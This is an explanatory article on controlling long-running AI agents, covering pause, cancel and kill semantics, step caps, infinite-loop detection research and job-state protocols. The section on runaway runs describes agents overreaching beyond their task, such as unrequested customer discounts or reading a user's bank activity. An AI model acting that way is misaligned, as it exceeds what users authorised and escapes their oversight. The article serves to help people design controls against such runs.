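# Starting, pausing and stopping asynchronous AI agents, and the runaway runs these controls are meant to prevent

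## How an AI agent runs, and why one request and one reply do not suit it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Companies and individuals use agents to write software, do research and trace faults in computer systems. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and may last seconds or days. Longer runs are usually asynchronous, meaning that the work continues after the requester stops waiting and the result arrives later. Such runs need controls to start, pause, resume and stop them. A runaway run is one that keeps acting, spending or multiplying beyond what its user intended, with nothing effective to end it.

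Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, paid for a runaway run in the summer of 2026 and recounts it in *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026). A software glitch had erased the chat history in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Albergotti asked the reinstalled program to revive an ambitious project on a Mac Mini that Albergotti uses remotely. Albergotti, the only person who could have stopped the run, then spent two weeks in Europe with a poor connection and did not check the agent, which went through the same data again and again. Because Albergotti had never set a limit on automatic top-ups, OpenAI kept charging $5 for more credit, on some days more than 20 times, and the bill came to just under $500. Codex's later explanation was that the agent had taken its prompt, which Codex had also written, "too literally". A model's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence, so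 the exact cause is uncertain.

### The agent loop

The agent on that Mac Mini was running a simple loop, which Bolin (2026) of OpenAI describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program sends the model a text containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as run a command or query a database. If the model returns a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

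The text the model reads on each pass through the loop is its context, and each pass is a step. Vendors disagree about the word "turn". Anthropic uses it for a single pass, while Bolin uses it for everything between the user's message and the final answer. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a short run in which an agent fixes failing tests in a program. In the first step, the agent runs the tests and three fail. In the second, it reads the code and the test file. In the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix without calling a tool, so the run ends.

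The basic loop doesn't track steps or spending, and it runs until the model produces the right kind of message. This is rarely a problem for narrow requests. Anthropic estimates that a question about which files are in a folder takes two or three steps. An open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time unless the developer sets a limit. Bolin says a single message could lead to hundreds of tool calls. The context grows with each call, so later steps tend to cost more than earlier ones.

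Suppose an online shop's checkout begins to fail at two in the morning. An alert starts an agent that can query the shop's logs, restart a service, email customers and open further investigations, each of which is a new run with its own task. The agent first queries the payment service's log and finds that requests are timing out. The cause could be a faulty release the previous evening, an overloaded database or an outage at the card processor. The agent gathers evidence on each possibility, perhaps by opening a separate investigation for each. It may then restart the payment service and email the customers whose orders failed.

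The shop is invented, but companies sell agents much like this one. PagerDuty (2026), whose software alerts engineers when systems break, describes building an agent that proposes several possible causes of a fault and starts another agent, called a subagent, to test each one.

### What a request and a reply take for granted

Most web software works by request and reply. A program sends a request, holds the connection open and waits while the server does the work. The server then sends one reply, which ends the exchange. Programmers call this synchronous, and it works well for looking up the price of a pair of shoes. It depends on four assumptions: the reply will come soon, little of consequence will happen before it comes, the caller has already supplied everything relevant, and a broken connection means the exchange is finished. With the shop's agent, all four can be false.

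No one knows in advance how long an agent's run will take, because what the agent does next depends on what its last query returned. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily, and one said that a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding sessions from January to September 2026, the median length of an agent's turn hardly changed, but about one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. The first version of PagerDuty's agent tested hypotheses one after another, and it could take over ten minutes on a moderately complex fault with three or four candidate causes.

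Connections do not stay open that long. Ordinary web requests typically close after 60 seconds, according to Google's developer guide *Background execution*. Serverless functions, which are pieces of code that a cloud provider runs on demand so that the customer need not manage a server, have time limits too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let them run for up to five minutes in 2014, fifteen from 2018 and, since September 2026, ninety on one class of machine (AWS, 2026). The ninety-minute limit applies only to asynchronous calls and to calls triggered by queues and similar event sources, so a caller who waits for the reply still gets fifteen minutes.

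Even ninety minutes may be too short if the agent has to ask a person a question. People take minutes to hours to answer, according to *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to humans. In *AI Agents should be serverless and durable*, van Dongen and Shilman (2025) imagine an agent that waits three hours for approval to send an email. They were writing for Restate, a company that sells a solution to this problem, but the problem is real. The agent can keep its process open and occupy a machine the whole time, or it can save its state, shut down and restart when the answer arrives. *A2H* uses the first method for permissions and urgent questions and the second for everything else. If the shop's agent needs permission at two in the morning to email 400 customers, though, the second makes more sense.

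A synchronous caller also tends to treat the reply as the result, but for an agent the reply may be the least important part. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, and the closing message merely reports it. Such a change outside the agent is called a side effect. Suppose the shop's agent emails the customers in its sixth step and the connection times out during the seventh. The caller gets an error and naturally tries again, so the customers get a second email. Asynchronous calls do not prevent this. By default, AWS retries a failed asynchronous function up to twice, and it warns that functions that run longer leave more time for duplicates. It advises developers to make operations such as payments idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once.

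The caller may also learn something useful while the agent is running. For example, an engineer responding to an alert may know that a colleague released new code ten minutes before it. PagerDuty's first agent could not accept new information during a run, so the engineer had to wait for it to finish and start it again with the new fact included. The agent therefore spent minutes of a live incident working without information that the engineer already had. The later design puts the engineer's messages at the front of the queue, ahead of results from subagents. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud servers and personal devices, distinguishes three kinds of message that plain request and reply does not support: a reply, which answers a question the agent has asked; steering, which changes the rest of the current work; and queueing, which asks for something to be done after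 it.

Finally, an agent can keep running after the user loses the connection to it. Microsoft's *Handling Long-Running Operations with Background Responses* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because the agent continues on the server and no work is lost when the network drops. It also means that the user can no longer stop the agent by closing the laptop. *Nexus* similarly warns programmers that cancelling the wait for an action on another machine does not prove that the action has stopped.

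### The asynchronous alternative

An asynchronous interface splits the single exchange into several short ones. The caller requests the work and immediately receives an identifier, which it can use later to check on the run, collect the result or request a stop. HTTP, the web's protocol, has long had a status code for the first reply, "202 Accepted", which acknowledges a request without promising that it will succeed. *202 Accepted*, a reference page for web developers, explains that HTTP has no standard way to report the outcome later. Every provider therefore has to design the later exchanges itself.

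In Google's version, which is typical, a background run is in progress, waiting for the caller to act, completed, failed or cancelled, and the caller's program checks its status every few seconds. *Richard* (2026), a prototype for controlling long tasks by voice from a phone, separately records whether the user is connected, how far the task has got and whether the user has received the result. The user can therefore hang up without stopping the work and come back later to continue, revise or cancel it.

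Running agents asynchronously adds complexity that many tasks do not justify. PagerDuty's engineers found that when two subagents finished close together, both tried to wake the main agent at once, and the second could overwrite what the first had delivered. They added a queue, then a lock because the queue alone did not fully fix the problem. They later removed much of what they had built around the queue and lock, and they now advise others to check first whether asking for progress every few seconds is enough, as it usually is for subagents that run for minutes.

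A user who waits for an agent to finish can also supervise it. Ten of the 12 people whom Pu and colleagues interviewed often watched their agents to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. In *SWE-chat*, hands-off sessions used roughly three times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) per hundred lines of finished code as sessions in which the person and the agent worked together. People may well choose the hands-off style for different kinds of task, so this difference is not a reliable measure of how many tokens supervision saves.

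Watching an agent is less effective than it sounds, however. Most of the same interviewees could not follow the agents' running commentary, and one regularly missed the end of a run while looking straight at it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 63% rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. People can tolerate that for half a minute but not for three hours, so watching works only until roughly the point where attention gives out. If the shop's engineer asks whether checkout is failing right now, the agent needs two or three steps and the engineer may as well wait. Finding out why it is failing can take too long to watch, so the engineer needs a way to control the agent from a distance.

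### Start, pause, resume, cancel and kill

Button labels vary by product. The important differences are in what happens to the run's state (its task and the record of its steps so far) and to any work under way when somebody presses the button.

| Control | The run's state | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The system creates it and gives it an identifier | There is none yet |
| Pause | The system keeps it for later | Usually finishes, and no new step begins |
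| Resume | The run continues from the state the system kept | The next step begins |
| Cancel | The run closes for good, after any clean-up | Receives a request to stop, and may finish anyway |
| Kill | The run closes at once, without clean-up | May continue on another machine |

Suppose the shop's agent has made a tool call that emails 400 customers, and the engineer presses pause after 150 emails have gone out. In most designs, the other 250 go out too. Stairwell's *Pausing, Resuming, and Cancelling*, the manual for an agent that conducts investigations, explains that a pause takes effect at the next boundary between steps, after any work in progress has finished. For background runs, the screen shows the pause as pending until the run acknowledges it.

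An agent resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. The findings in that copy may be out of date by then. If a colleague fixes a fault by restarting the payment service during the pause, the resumed agent will still reason from logs that show the fault, unless one of its next steps is to check again. A pause may also end without anyone resuming the run. In Stairwell's product, a background run that nobody resumes eventually writes a report from the evidence it has and finishes. This is reasonable, but an engineer who paused the run overnight might expect to find it still paused.

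Cancelling a run sends it a request to end itself. The clearest account is *Cancellation and termination* by Temporal, whose software keeps long business processes going through crashes. Once a process receives the request, it can release what it holds, undo earlier steps and notify other systems before it closes. The developer has to write that clean-up, and the long-running parts have to check in regularly, because they only receive the request when they check in. A part that never checks in runs to completion. If the shop's email tool checks in between messages, cancelling after 150 emails stops it at about 150, but otherwise all 400 customers get an email.

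Killing a process, which Temporal calls termination, doesn't require the process to cooperate, so it works even when a bug has frozen the process. The process gets no notice and does no clean-up. Work that another program is carrying out can continue. In a thread on Temporal's user forum, *Difference between Cancel and Terminate in Workflow*, a developer is puzzled to see work carry on after a termination. The answer is that termination is a hard stop for the workflow but not for the worker, the separate program that carries out its tasks. Similarly, killing the shop's agent closes the run, but a mail server that already holds 400 addresses can still send to them, and no control in the table can recall an email that has been sent.

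### Runs that repeat, multiply or overreach

Which control would help depends on how a run has got out of hand, and there are at least three ways.

A run may repeat the same steps. Albergotti's agent reviewed the same data over and over, and the shop's agent could keep retrying a log query that fails each time. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call the general fault an infinite agentic loop, a path in the program that can keep triggering model calls or tool calls with no effective limit. They built a tool that looks for such paths in source code without running it, and applied it to 6,549 public agent projects. It reported 74 suspected cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit. In one, a program asks a model for a plan, fails to parse the answer, discards the error and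 asks again, for as long as the answers stay malformed. Another 16 cases came from loops that continue as long as the model requests tools, and 14 from agents that converse with each other with no limit on turns.

Hou and colleagues found faults in 47 of 6,549 projects, which is under one per cent. That figure is better read as a minimum, because they looked only for faults visible in the code. They left out runs that make no progress because of what the text means, which could include those of an agent that takes its prompt too literally. However, the 68 confirmed cases are loops that could run forever, and the researchers did not observe all of them doing so.

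Runs can also multiply. If the shop's agent opens three more investigations, and each new investigation opens another three, there will be 121 runs after four rounds, including the original, even if no run repeats a step. Alerts can create a cycle too, in which an agent restarts a service, the restart sets off an alert, and the alert starts another agent. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, lets alerts open investigations automatically and by default caps them at 50 new ones every 20 minutes. The cap limits the rate but not the total, and still allows 3,600 a day. It does not count investigations that people start by hand.

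In the third kind of runaway run, the agent makes steady progress but goes far beyond its task. The shop's agent finds the faulty release and reverses it, then rewrites the checkout code to prevent a recurrence and sends every customer an apology with a discount. Each step follows sensibly from the one before. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses milder examples in an experiment that simulates a day of errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 served the day's goals and 7 went beyond them. In one of the 7, the agent telephones the airport without being asked, and in another it reads the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The researchers wrote these actions into the scenario, so they don't show how often agents overreach. The closest figure is from *From Delegation to Action Approval*, where 41% of the developers often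 met solutions more elaborate than the task needed. This is overreach in what the agent produces, and it can occur in a run of normal length.

Overreach is the hardest of the three faults to detect from outside. A program can count runs and detect when the same query arrives for the fortieth time. But it can't detect that giving every customer a discount was not part of repairing a checkout unless it has information about what the shop wanted. Repetition is by far the easiest to detect, and it was the fault that users of the first popular agents ran into in 2023.

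## 2023: agents that prompt themselves, endless loops and limits on steps

Two free programs made AI agents popular in the spring of 2023, and both could run indefinitely. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, shared the prototype of BabyAGI on 28 March. Two days later Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a software company in Edinburgh, posted Auto-GPT on the code-sharing site GitHub. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) describes such programs as software that turns GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, into an assistant that can act on the internet. The user set a goal once, and the model's own output then supplied each new instruction.

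### Approval at every step, or none

In its normal mode, Auto-GPT shows the user the model's reasoning, its plan and the next command it proposes, such as a web search, then waits. Under the early instructions, the user types "NEXT COMMAND" to continue. A later version accepts "y" for one command, "n" to exit and "y -N" for N commands, so "y -10" allows ten before the program waits again. This lets the user control how long the run lasts, but it is tedious. A task of 50 steps needs 50 approvals, or five if the user approves ten steps at a time, but then the user doesn't check most of the commands before they run.

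Continuous mode, which the user turns on with the option `--continuous`, removes the approvals. The model's commands then run one after another until the program finishes or someone presses Ctrl+C. The early instructions advise against this mode because the AI may "run forever" or do things the user would not normally authorise. They also tell users to set spending limits with OpenAI. The documentation for the command-line version of the project, now spelled AutoGPT, still has the warning.

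BabyAGI, which is only 105 lines of code, runs in a cycle with no approval step. Its documentation describes the cycle as an infinite loop. The program takes the first task from a list, prompts the model to carry it out and stores the result. It then prompts the model for new tasks based on the result, prompts it again to put the whole list in order of priority, and returns to the top of the list. If the goal were to find out why an online shop's checkout is failing, the first task might be to list possible causes. The model would then propose checking the payment service, the database and the card processor, and each check could lead to several more.

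This process tends not to end because each cycle removes one task and adds new ones. If each cycle adds three, a list that starts with one task has 21 after ten cycles. If each adds one, the list never gets shorter. The program can only run out of work if the model suggests fewer than one new task per cycle on average. None of the documented steps checks whether the program has reached its goal. According to Kahn, Nakajima's original version did not act on its answers, so an endless run cost money but changed nothing outside the program. Other developers soon built versions that did act on their answers.

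### What users saw

Reports of loops appeared within two weeks. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) mentions users whose copies were still looping after running all night. *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the program repeating its research or brainstorming more than 20 times in a row when a user wanted an advertising campaign for a nonprofit. *Auto-GPT* records another user's trial, in which the program had to find a simple, healthy recipe. It opened a recipe website, failed to extract an answer and searched the same site several times. Analytics India Magazine quotes a Reddit user who complained of having to pay for the loops.

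These anecdotes don't establish how often Auto-GPT got stuck, but the recipe trial shows how it could happen. The model identified that an action had failed, then selected the same action again. Xiao blamed Auto-GPT's small set of commands and GPT-4's weakness at breaking a goal into parts that those commands could handle.

Xiao also calculated that a task of 50 steps, each filling GPT-4's 8,000-token context, would cost $14.40. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 reply tokens, so a step with 6,400 prompt tokens and 1,600 reply tokens cost $0.192 + $0.096 = $0.288. The total is probably too high for a typical task, since early steps do not fill the context, but repeating one failed search 50 times could cost as much as 50 useful steps. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk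 of these programs.

Some observers expected the problem to go away quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the complaint that users had to watch for loops by writing in *On AutoGPT* that this was "easy enough to fix", and one fix already existed.

### The step cap

LangChain is an open-source toolkit for building programs on top of language models. Its agent loop originally began with `while True`, which repeats forever unless a command inside the loop ends it. A code change titled *add logic for agent stopping* replaced this with a loop that counts steps and continues only while the count is below a number called `max_iterations`. The change is number 420 in a series that had reached 800 by 30 January (LangChain, 2023), so the step cap is almost certainly older than Auto-GPT. The default was no limit, so developers had to set one themselves.

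LangChain's guide *Max Iterations* demonstrates the step limit with a prompt designed to trap an agent. The prompt instructs the model to use only a tool called Jester, which does not exist. It also says that the tool will not work until the third call and that anyone who says Jester is not a valid tool is lying. The agent calls Jester, gets an error and calls it again. With a cap of two iterations, the program then stops and returns "Agent stopped due to max iterations."

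Developers can instead have the program make one last call to the model, which writes an answer from the steps so far. In the demonstration, the answer was "Jester is the tool to use for this question." This answer is worse than the fixed message because it looks like a result. A developer who chooses this option needs another way to tell users that the run hit its limit.

A cap on steps does not limit time, since one step may take a second and the next several minutes. LangChain (2023) added a separate time limit in April for this reason. LangChain also adapted Nakajima's program, and the version in its *BabyAGI* runs until the task list is empty or the count reaches a maximum.

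Toolkits now often limit the number of steps by default. LangChain's `max_iterations` defaults to 15 steps and comes with a warning that removing the limit could lead to an infinite loop. Embabel's `maxToolIterations` defaults to 20 and Koog's `maxAgentIterations` to 50. OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its `max_turns` limit. LangGraph, LangChain's system for building an agent as a graph of connected parts, has a "recursion limit" on the number of steps through the graph.

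These numbers are hard to compare because a step in one toolkit may include much more work than a step in another. TanStack's *maxIterations*, for example, counts the model's turns, and according to its documentation, the model can request many tool calls in a single turn. Under such a cap, the shop's agent could email all 400 customers in one step.

A good step limit is also hard to choose. Fifteen steps may be plenty for finding a failed payment in a log, but Bolin's coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* notes that a complex graph may reach the default limit without any fault, and shows developers how to raise it, using 1,000 as the example. At Xiao's 2023 price for a full step, a stuck run can cost up to $4.32 with a limit of 15 steps and up to $288 with a limit of 1,000.

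Users still report loops. *Agent mode can enter infinite execution loop*, an open entry in the bug tracker of the game-software company Unity, describes an assistant that sometimes never finishes a simple debugging task. The suggested workaround is to stop it by hand and try again. In *Cursor Auto mode enter and endless loop*, a user of the coding program Cursor left the computer for about ten minutes and came back to find the agent repeating itself. Reports like these rarely show whether a limit was missing, too high or in the wrong place, but source code can.

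### Loops that a cap does not cover

The infinite agentic loops that Hou and colleagues found in source code all contain a feedback path, which leads from the result of a step back to the same step, with no effective limit. They list a missing exit as a cause in only 23 of the 68 failures they confirmed. Most of the failures had some kind of exit, but it depended on something the program could not guarantee, such as the model no longer calling tools.

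The program IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data, limits and exits, because many agent loops do not look like loops in the code. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can make a loop by connecting part A to part B and part B back to part A, without writing a loop statement.

IAL-Scan then builds a graph from the description. The nodes include the commands that control repetition, the costly calls and the places where stored data grows. The edges show how the program can move between them. A loop appears as a group of nodes that can all reach one another (a strongly connected component). IAL-Scan keeps a loop if the agent can enter it and it leads to a costly call or growing data. It drops harmless kinds, such as code that reads a long list page by page.

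For each remaining loop, IAL-Scan identifies what determines whether another pass begins, which could be a counter, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or something outside the program. It then checks whether any limit applies to the repeated path. A limit elsewhere in the project does not count. A language model, GPT-5.5, then reads the evidence for each candidate and can reject it for a specific reason, such as the code running only in tests. The model can't add candidates.

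The code analysis found 340 candidates, which the language model cut to the 74 reported cases. The researchers confirmed 68 of these, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were real loops, but each had a limit that IAL-Scan failed to recognise. The failures included unlimited retries, tool requests and conversations between agents, as well as nine workflows whose parts led back to one another and seven cases in which messages re-entered the program. Of the 68 loops, 65 could run up charges for model calls and 19 could fill the model's context.

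One failure is in Bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications. Its code for models from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, sends the conversation to the model and reads a field in the reply called `finish_reason`. If the field contains "tool_calls", the model is requesting a tool, and the program repeats the loop. When the tool is web search, the program first adds the model's request and a tool message to the conversation. The loop ends only when the model returns a different finish reason, because the code has no timeout and no limit on passes or searches.

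The code's `break` command only exits the inner loop, which goes through the model's tool calls. If the model calls a tool other than web search, the program skips the call and sends the same conversation to the model again, which may well produce the same reply.

If the conversation starts at C tokens and each pass adds a tokens, the model reads nC + an(n − 1)/2 tokens in total over n passes. With C = 2,000 and a = 1,000, it reads 65,000 tokens over ten passes and 5.15 million over a hundred, about 79 times as many.

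Hou and colleagues found a similar fault in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint for other developers. If the model returns nothing usable, the program adds "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

A cap can work as designed and still leave the run unbounded. The shop might cap every investigation at 15 steps, but have a second program grade the agent's report and start a new attempt if the grade is too low. If the agent can't diagnose the fault, it will keep taking 15 steps, failing and starting again, because there is no limit on attempts. IAL-Scan counts this as an uncovered loop, since the cap applies to the inner loop but not to the outer one that keeps repeating. A limit of three attempts would hold the total to 45 steps. Nested limits still multiply, though. If the program tries each model call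 up to five times, those 45 steps can produce 225 calls, not counting the grader's.

So a cap works only if it covers the right loop, and real projects get this wrong. It is unclear how many do. IAL-Scan analyses only Python projects that use one of eight toolkits, and it misses some failures. Hou and colleagues also ran two other detectors, both based on language models, and found seven more failures by checking the extra places these flagged. Two repeat runs of the whole IAL-Scan analysis caught only 64 and 60 of the 68 known failures, because the language model it uses rejected some real ones. Codex, one of the other detectors, found 50 of the 68, but this comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 are all failures that IAL-Scan had found. Some faults may also go unnoticed in use. Bisheng's users would not notice its fault if Moonshot's model always stopped after two searches.

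Hou and colleagues want toolkits to set default limits wherever a loop can arise, and to warn developers about loops that no limit covers. Such limits would guarantee that every run ends, but a 15-step cap would stop a run that needs one more step to finish as well as one that has been stuck since step three.

### Telling a stuck run from a slow one

The simplest way to spot a stuck run is to look for repeated tool calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes turning each call into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the tool and its inputs are the same. If two calls no more than a set number of steps apart have the same hash, the program reports a loop. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that compares its 20 most recent calls in this way and catches stuck loops within three repetitions. Older safeguards counted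 repeated use of the same kind of tool, so they could not always distinguish an agent reading 20 different files from one reading the same file 20 times.

Some repetition is useful. After restarting the payment service, the shop's agent should keep checking its status until it responds. *DeLoop* (2026) therefore counts a step as a repeat only if the tool, the inputs and the result all match an earlier step. In its example, an agent counting clusters of servers searches for an unvisited server three times but never marks the one it finds as visited, so it gets the same coordinates each time. A status check that changes from "starting" to "ready" is not a repeat, but three checks in a row that return "starting" still count as repeats. The rule can also miss real loops. If a log query returns a new timestamp every time, no two results match, so the rule would not detect an agent that ran the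 query all night.

A program that detects repeated calls can send the model a reminder instead of ending the run immediately. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the software adds a reminder to the model's context after five identical calls in a row. It ends the run only if the calls keep failing in the same way and reach eight. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for processing genetic data, uses a reminder that forces the model to write a summary. The reminder fired 14 times in six sessions and stopped the loop in 12 cases. The other two loops ran until they hit the cap on calls. Fourteen cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and the system used an open model prone to repeating a call after finishing its task. Models that get stuck for other reasons may not respond as well.

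An agent can also make no progress without repeating a call, for example by searching for the same thing in different words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests checking whether the agent's state has changed in the last few steps, but it is hard to decide what to include in the state. If it covers only the files and services that the agent can change, an agent that reads 40 logs to find a fault will look stuck. If it includes the record of the agent's steps, it changes at every step and the check never detects a stuck agent. An agent that keeps making and reversing the same edit will appear to be making progress unless the program compares the current state with several earlier ones.

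Semantic early stopping ends a loop when the meaning of the drafts stops changing much. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested it on two agents that work for up to six rounds, one writing an answer and the other criticising it. A small model converts each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between successive drafts is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their embeddings, so it is zero when the embeddings point in the same direction. The loop ends when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the distances after each revision were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at round four. That draft scored 0.62 for quality and a later one would have scored 0.66, but a language model gave these scores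 and they are noisy.

On 60 test questions, this method used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds. Average quality fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scores were too noisy to rule out a fall of 0.02. A more elaborate version also had a model grade each draft before deciding whether to stop. It used 129% more tokens than six full rounds, because the grading used more tokens than stopping early saved.

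A plain cap of three rounds did better than either, saving 53% of the tokens at about the same quality. Stopping after the first draft saved 86% and gave the best average score of any practical method. The questions had short answers that often needed only one draft, so this was a poor test of whether extra rounds are worthwhile. Still, the results give no reason to prefer semantic stopping to a lower cap. Shrivastava's proof that the loop always ends also relies on a fixed maximum number of rounds, not on the drafts becoming more alike.

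All of these methods can stop a run that would have succeeded. *BAGEN* (2026) measured how often this happens when the model itself predicts at every turn whether the task is still feasible, and the run ends the first time it predicts that it is not. Depending on the model, this saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 saved the most, but 6.6% of its stops were false by the paper's measure. Anthropic's Opus was more cautious, saving 28% with 2.2% false stops.

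These figures are false-abort rates, where a false abort means stopping a run that would have succeeded. The savings apply only to failed runs, so the total bill probably falls by less.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the text of a coding agent's run, predicts whether the run will fail, and if so stops and restarts it. The operator chooses how many false stops to accept. The researchers set the monitor to allow false stops in 5%, 10% or 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. At 5% it stopped too few runs for restarting to help much, so they tested restarts at 10% and 25%. Any falsely stopped run that fails after its restart is a lost success, and at the 25% setting this could happen to up to a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Failure is hard to predict partly because many failing runs look normal. In an analysis the paper cites, 54.9% of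 failing runs stayed close in structure to known good ones.

Users may not notice false stops, because they can't tell from a run's early end that it was about to succeed. *StopLoss* (2026) warns that stopping early can "silently reduce an agent's success rate", so it reports false stops alongside the savings.

A false stop does less harm if the run can continue afterwards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends that an agent that can't finish explain what it has done and keep its state, so that someone can resume the task. AutoGPT's command-line version now saves an agent's state when it terminates. If the shop's agent hits its cap while waiting for a slow database, a saved state lets an engineer raise the cap and continue from step 15. Without it, the engineer has to pay for the first 15 steps again, and the agent may repeat their side effects.

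## 2024 and 2025: agent runs become jobs that can be started, paused and resumed

An engineer can resume a stopped run only if its state is stored outside the program that was running it. Early versions of Auto-GPT ran in a terminal window, and pressing Ctrl+C ended the run. Over the next few years, AI companies and toolkit makers began to treat a run as a job, meaning a stored record with an identifier and a status that other programs can look up and change.

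### A run gets an identifier and a status

OpenAI's Assistants API was an early interface of this kind. OpenAI's *Assistants API deep dive* describes a run as an object that a developer's program creates and then checks periodically. A new run is `queued` and almost immediately `in_progress`. If the model calls one of the developer's own tools, the run changes to `requires_action` and waits for the developer's program to run the tool and submit the result, then returns to the queue. The run eventually ends as `completed`, `failed`, `cancelled`, `expired` or, if it reached a token limit, `incomplete`.

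Suppose the online shop had built its agent on this interface. When the model outputs a request to email 400 customers, the run waits in `requires_action`, and the shop's program can get an engineer's approval before sending anything. But the run expires about ten minutes after its creation, so an engineer who answers after an hour is too late. The interface also locks the conversation during a run, so nobody can add a message saying that a colleague has just released new code. The developer can't pause the run but can request cancellation, which puts it into `cancelling`, though OpenAI describes this as "attempted but not guaranteed".

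OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. It had announced the closure in *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025), describing the interface as an early approach to agents from before reasoning models. In the replacement, the Responses API, the developer's own program manages the loop of tool calls and so determines where the loop can stop.

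OpenAI offers a background mode for long responses. The developer's program keeps checking the response's status while it is `queued` or `in_progress`; any other status is final. The program can cancel the response, and cancelling it again is harmless because OpenAI just returns the final record. If the connection drops, the program can reconnect and request everything after a given event, such as event 42. The response keeps running while the program is disconnected, so reconnecting resumes only the display of the work. Background mode has no command for pausing a response.

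Closing the connection stops an ordinary response but not a background one. In *Best practices for handling long queue times with OpenAI's responses API*, a developer whose jobs had queued for more than 45 minutes worried that abandoning a job and resubmitting it could mean paying twice.

The status can also be wrong or uninformative. Jha (2025), in *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, reports cancelling a response within a second and seeing the status `cancelled`, but a few minutes later the status was `completed` and the full response was there. Another developer, in *Background mode requests stuck in ‘in_progress’ for 30+ minutes*, reports that calls that normally took two or three minutes got stuck. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the faults are.

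### Launch, pause, resume

In April 2025, HumanLayer, a company whose software helps agents contact people for approval, published twelve design principles for agents in *12 Factor Agents* (Dex, 2025). The sixth is that other programs should be able to launch, query, pause, resume and stop an agent through a simple interface. The agent should be able to pause when it has to wait for something slow, such as a person's answer, and a webhook (a message one program sends to another's web address when something happens) should be able to resume it.

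The fifth principle makes this easier. The program keeps one list of everything that has happened in the run, including the model's replies, the tool calls and their results. It can work out from the list which step comes next and what the agent is waiting for, so saving the list saves almost all of the run's state. Passwords and session identifiers are kept out of the list because they should not be in text that the model reads.

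Dex most wanted to be able to pause a run after the model chooses a tool but before the tool executes. Many toolkits of the time could pause a run, but not at that point. Dex argues that this leaves developers with three poor options. They can hold the run in memory while it waits for approval, and lose it if the process stops. They can restrict the agent to harmless tools such as search, or they can give it powerful tools and let it use them without review.

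### The states that different systems share

If the agent and the software doing the work come from different companies, they need a shared set of job states. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that one agent can hand a task to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and a November 2025 version added tasks for long-running calls.

The names differ, but the states mostly fit one diagram. A run starts as queued and becomes running when a worker program picks it up. It can then move to waiting for input if the agent asks a question, or to paused if someone asks it to stop temporarily. An answer or a resume command returns it to running. A cancel request in any of these states moves the run to cancelling and then normally to cancelled. If the work finishes or fails before the request takes effect, the run moves from cancelling to completed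 or failed instead. Cancelled, failed and completed are final states.

| State | Assistants API | Background mode | A2A 1.0 | MCP Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queued | `queued` | `queued` | `SUBMITTED` | None |
| Running | `in_progress` | `in_progress` | `WORKING` | `working` |
| Waiting for input | `requires_action` | None | `INPUT_REQUIRED`, `AUTH_REQUIRED` | `input_required` |
| Paused | None | None | None | None |
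| Cancelling | `cancelling` | None | None | None |
| Cancelled | `cancelled` | `cancelled` | `CANCELED` | `cancelled` |
| Failed | `failed`, `expired`, `incomplete` | `failed`, `incomplete` | `FAILED`, `REJECTED` | `failed` |
| Completed | `completed` | `completed` | `COMPLETED` | `completed` |

None of the four has a paused state. The closest is waiting for input, but a run enters that state only when the agent or the server needs something. If the shop's agent hands an investigation to another company's agent through A2A, the engineer can cancel that investigation but has no standard command to pause it.

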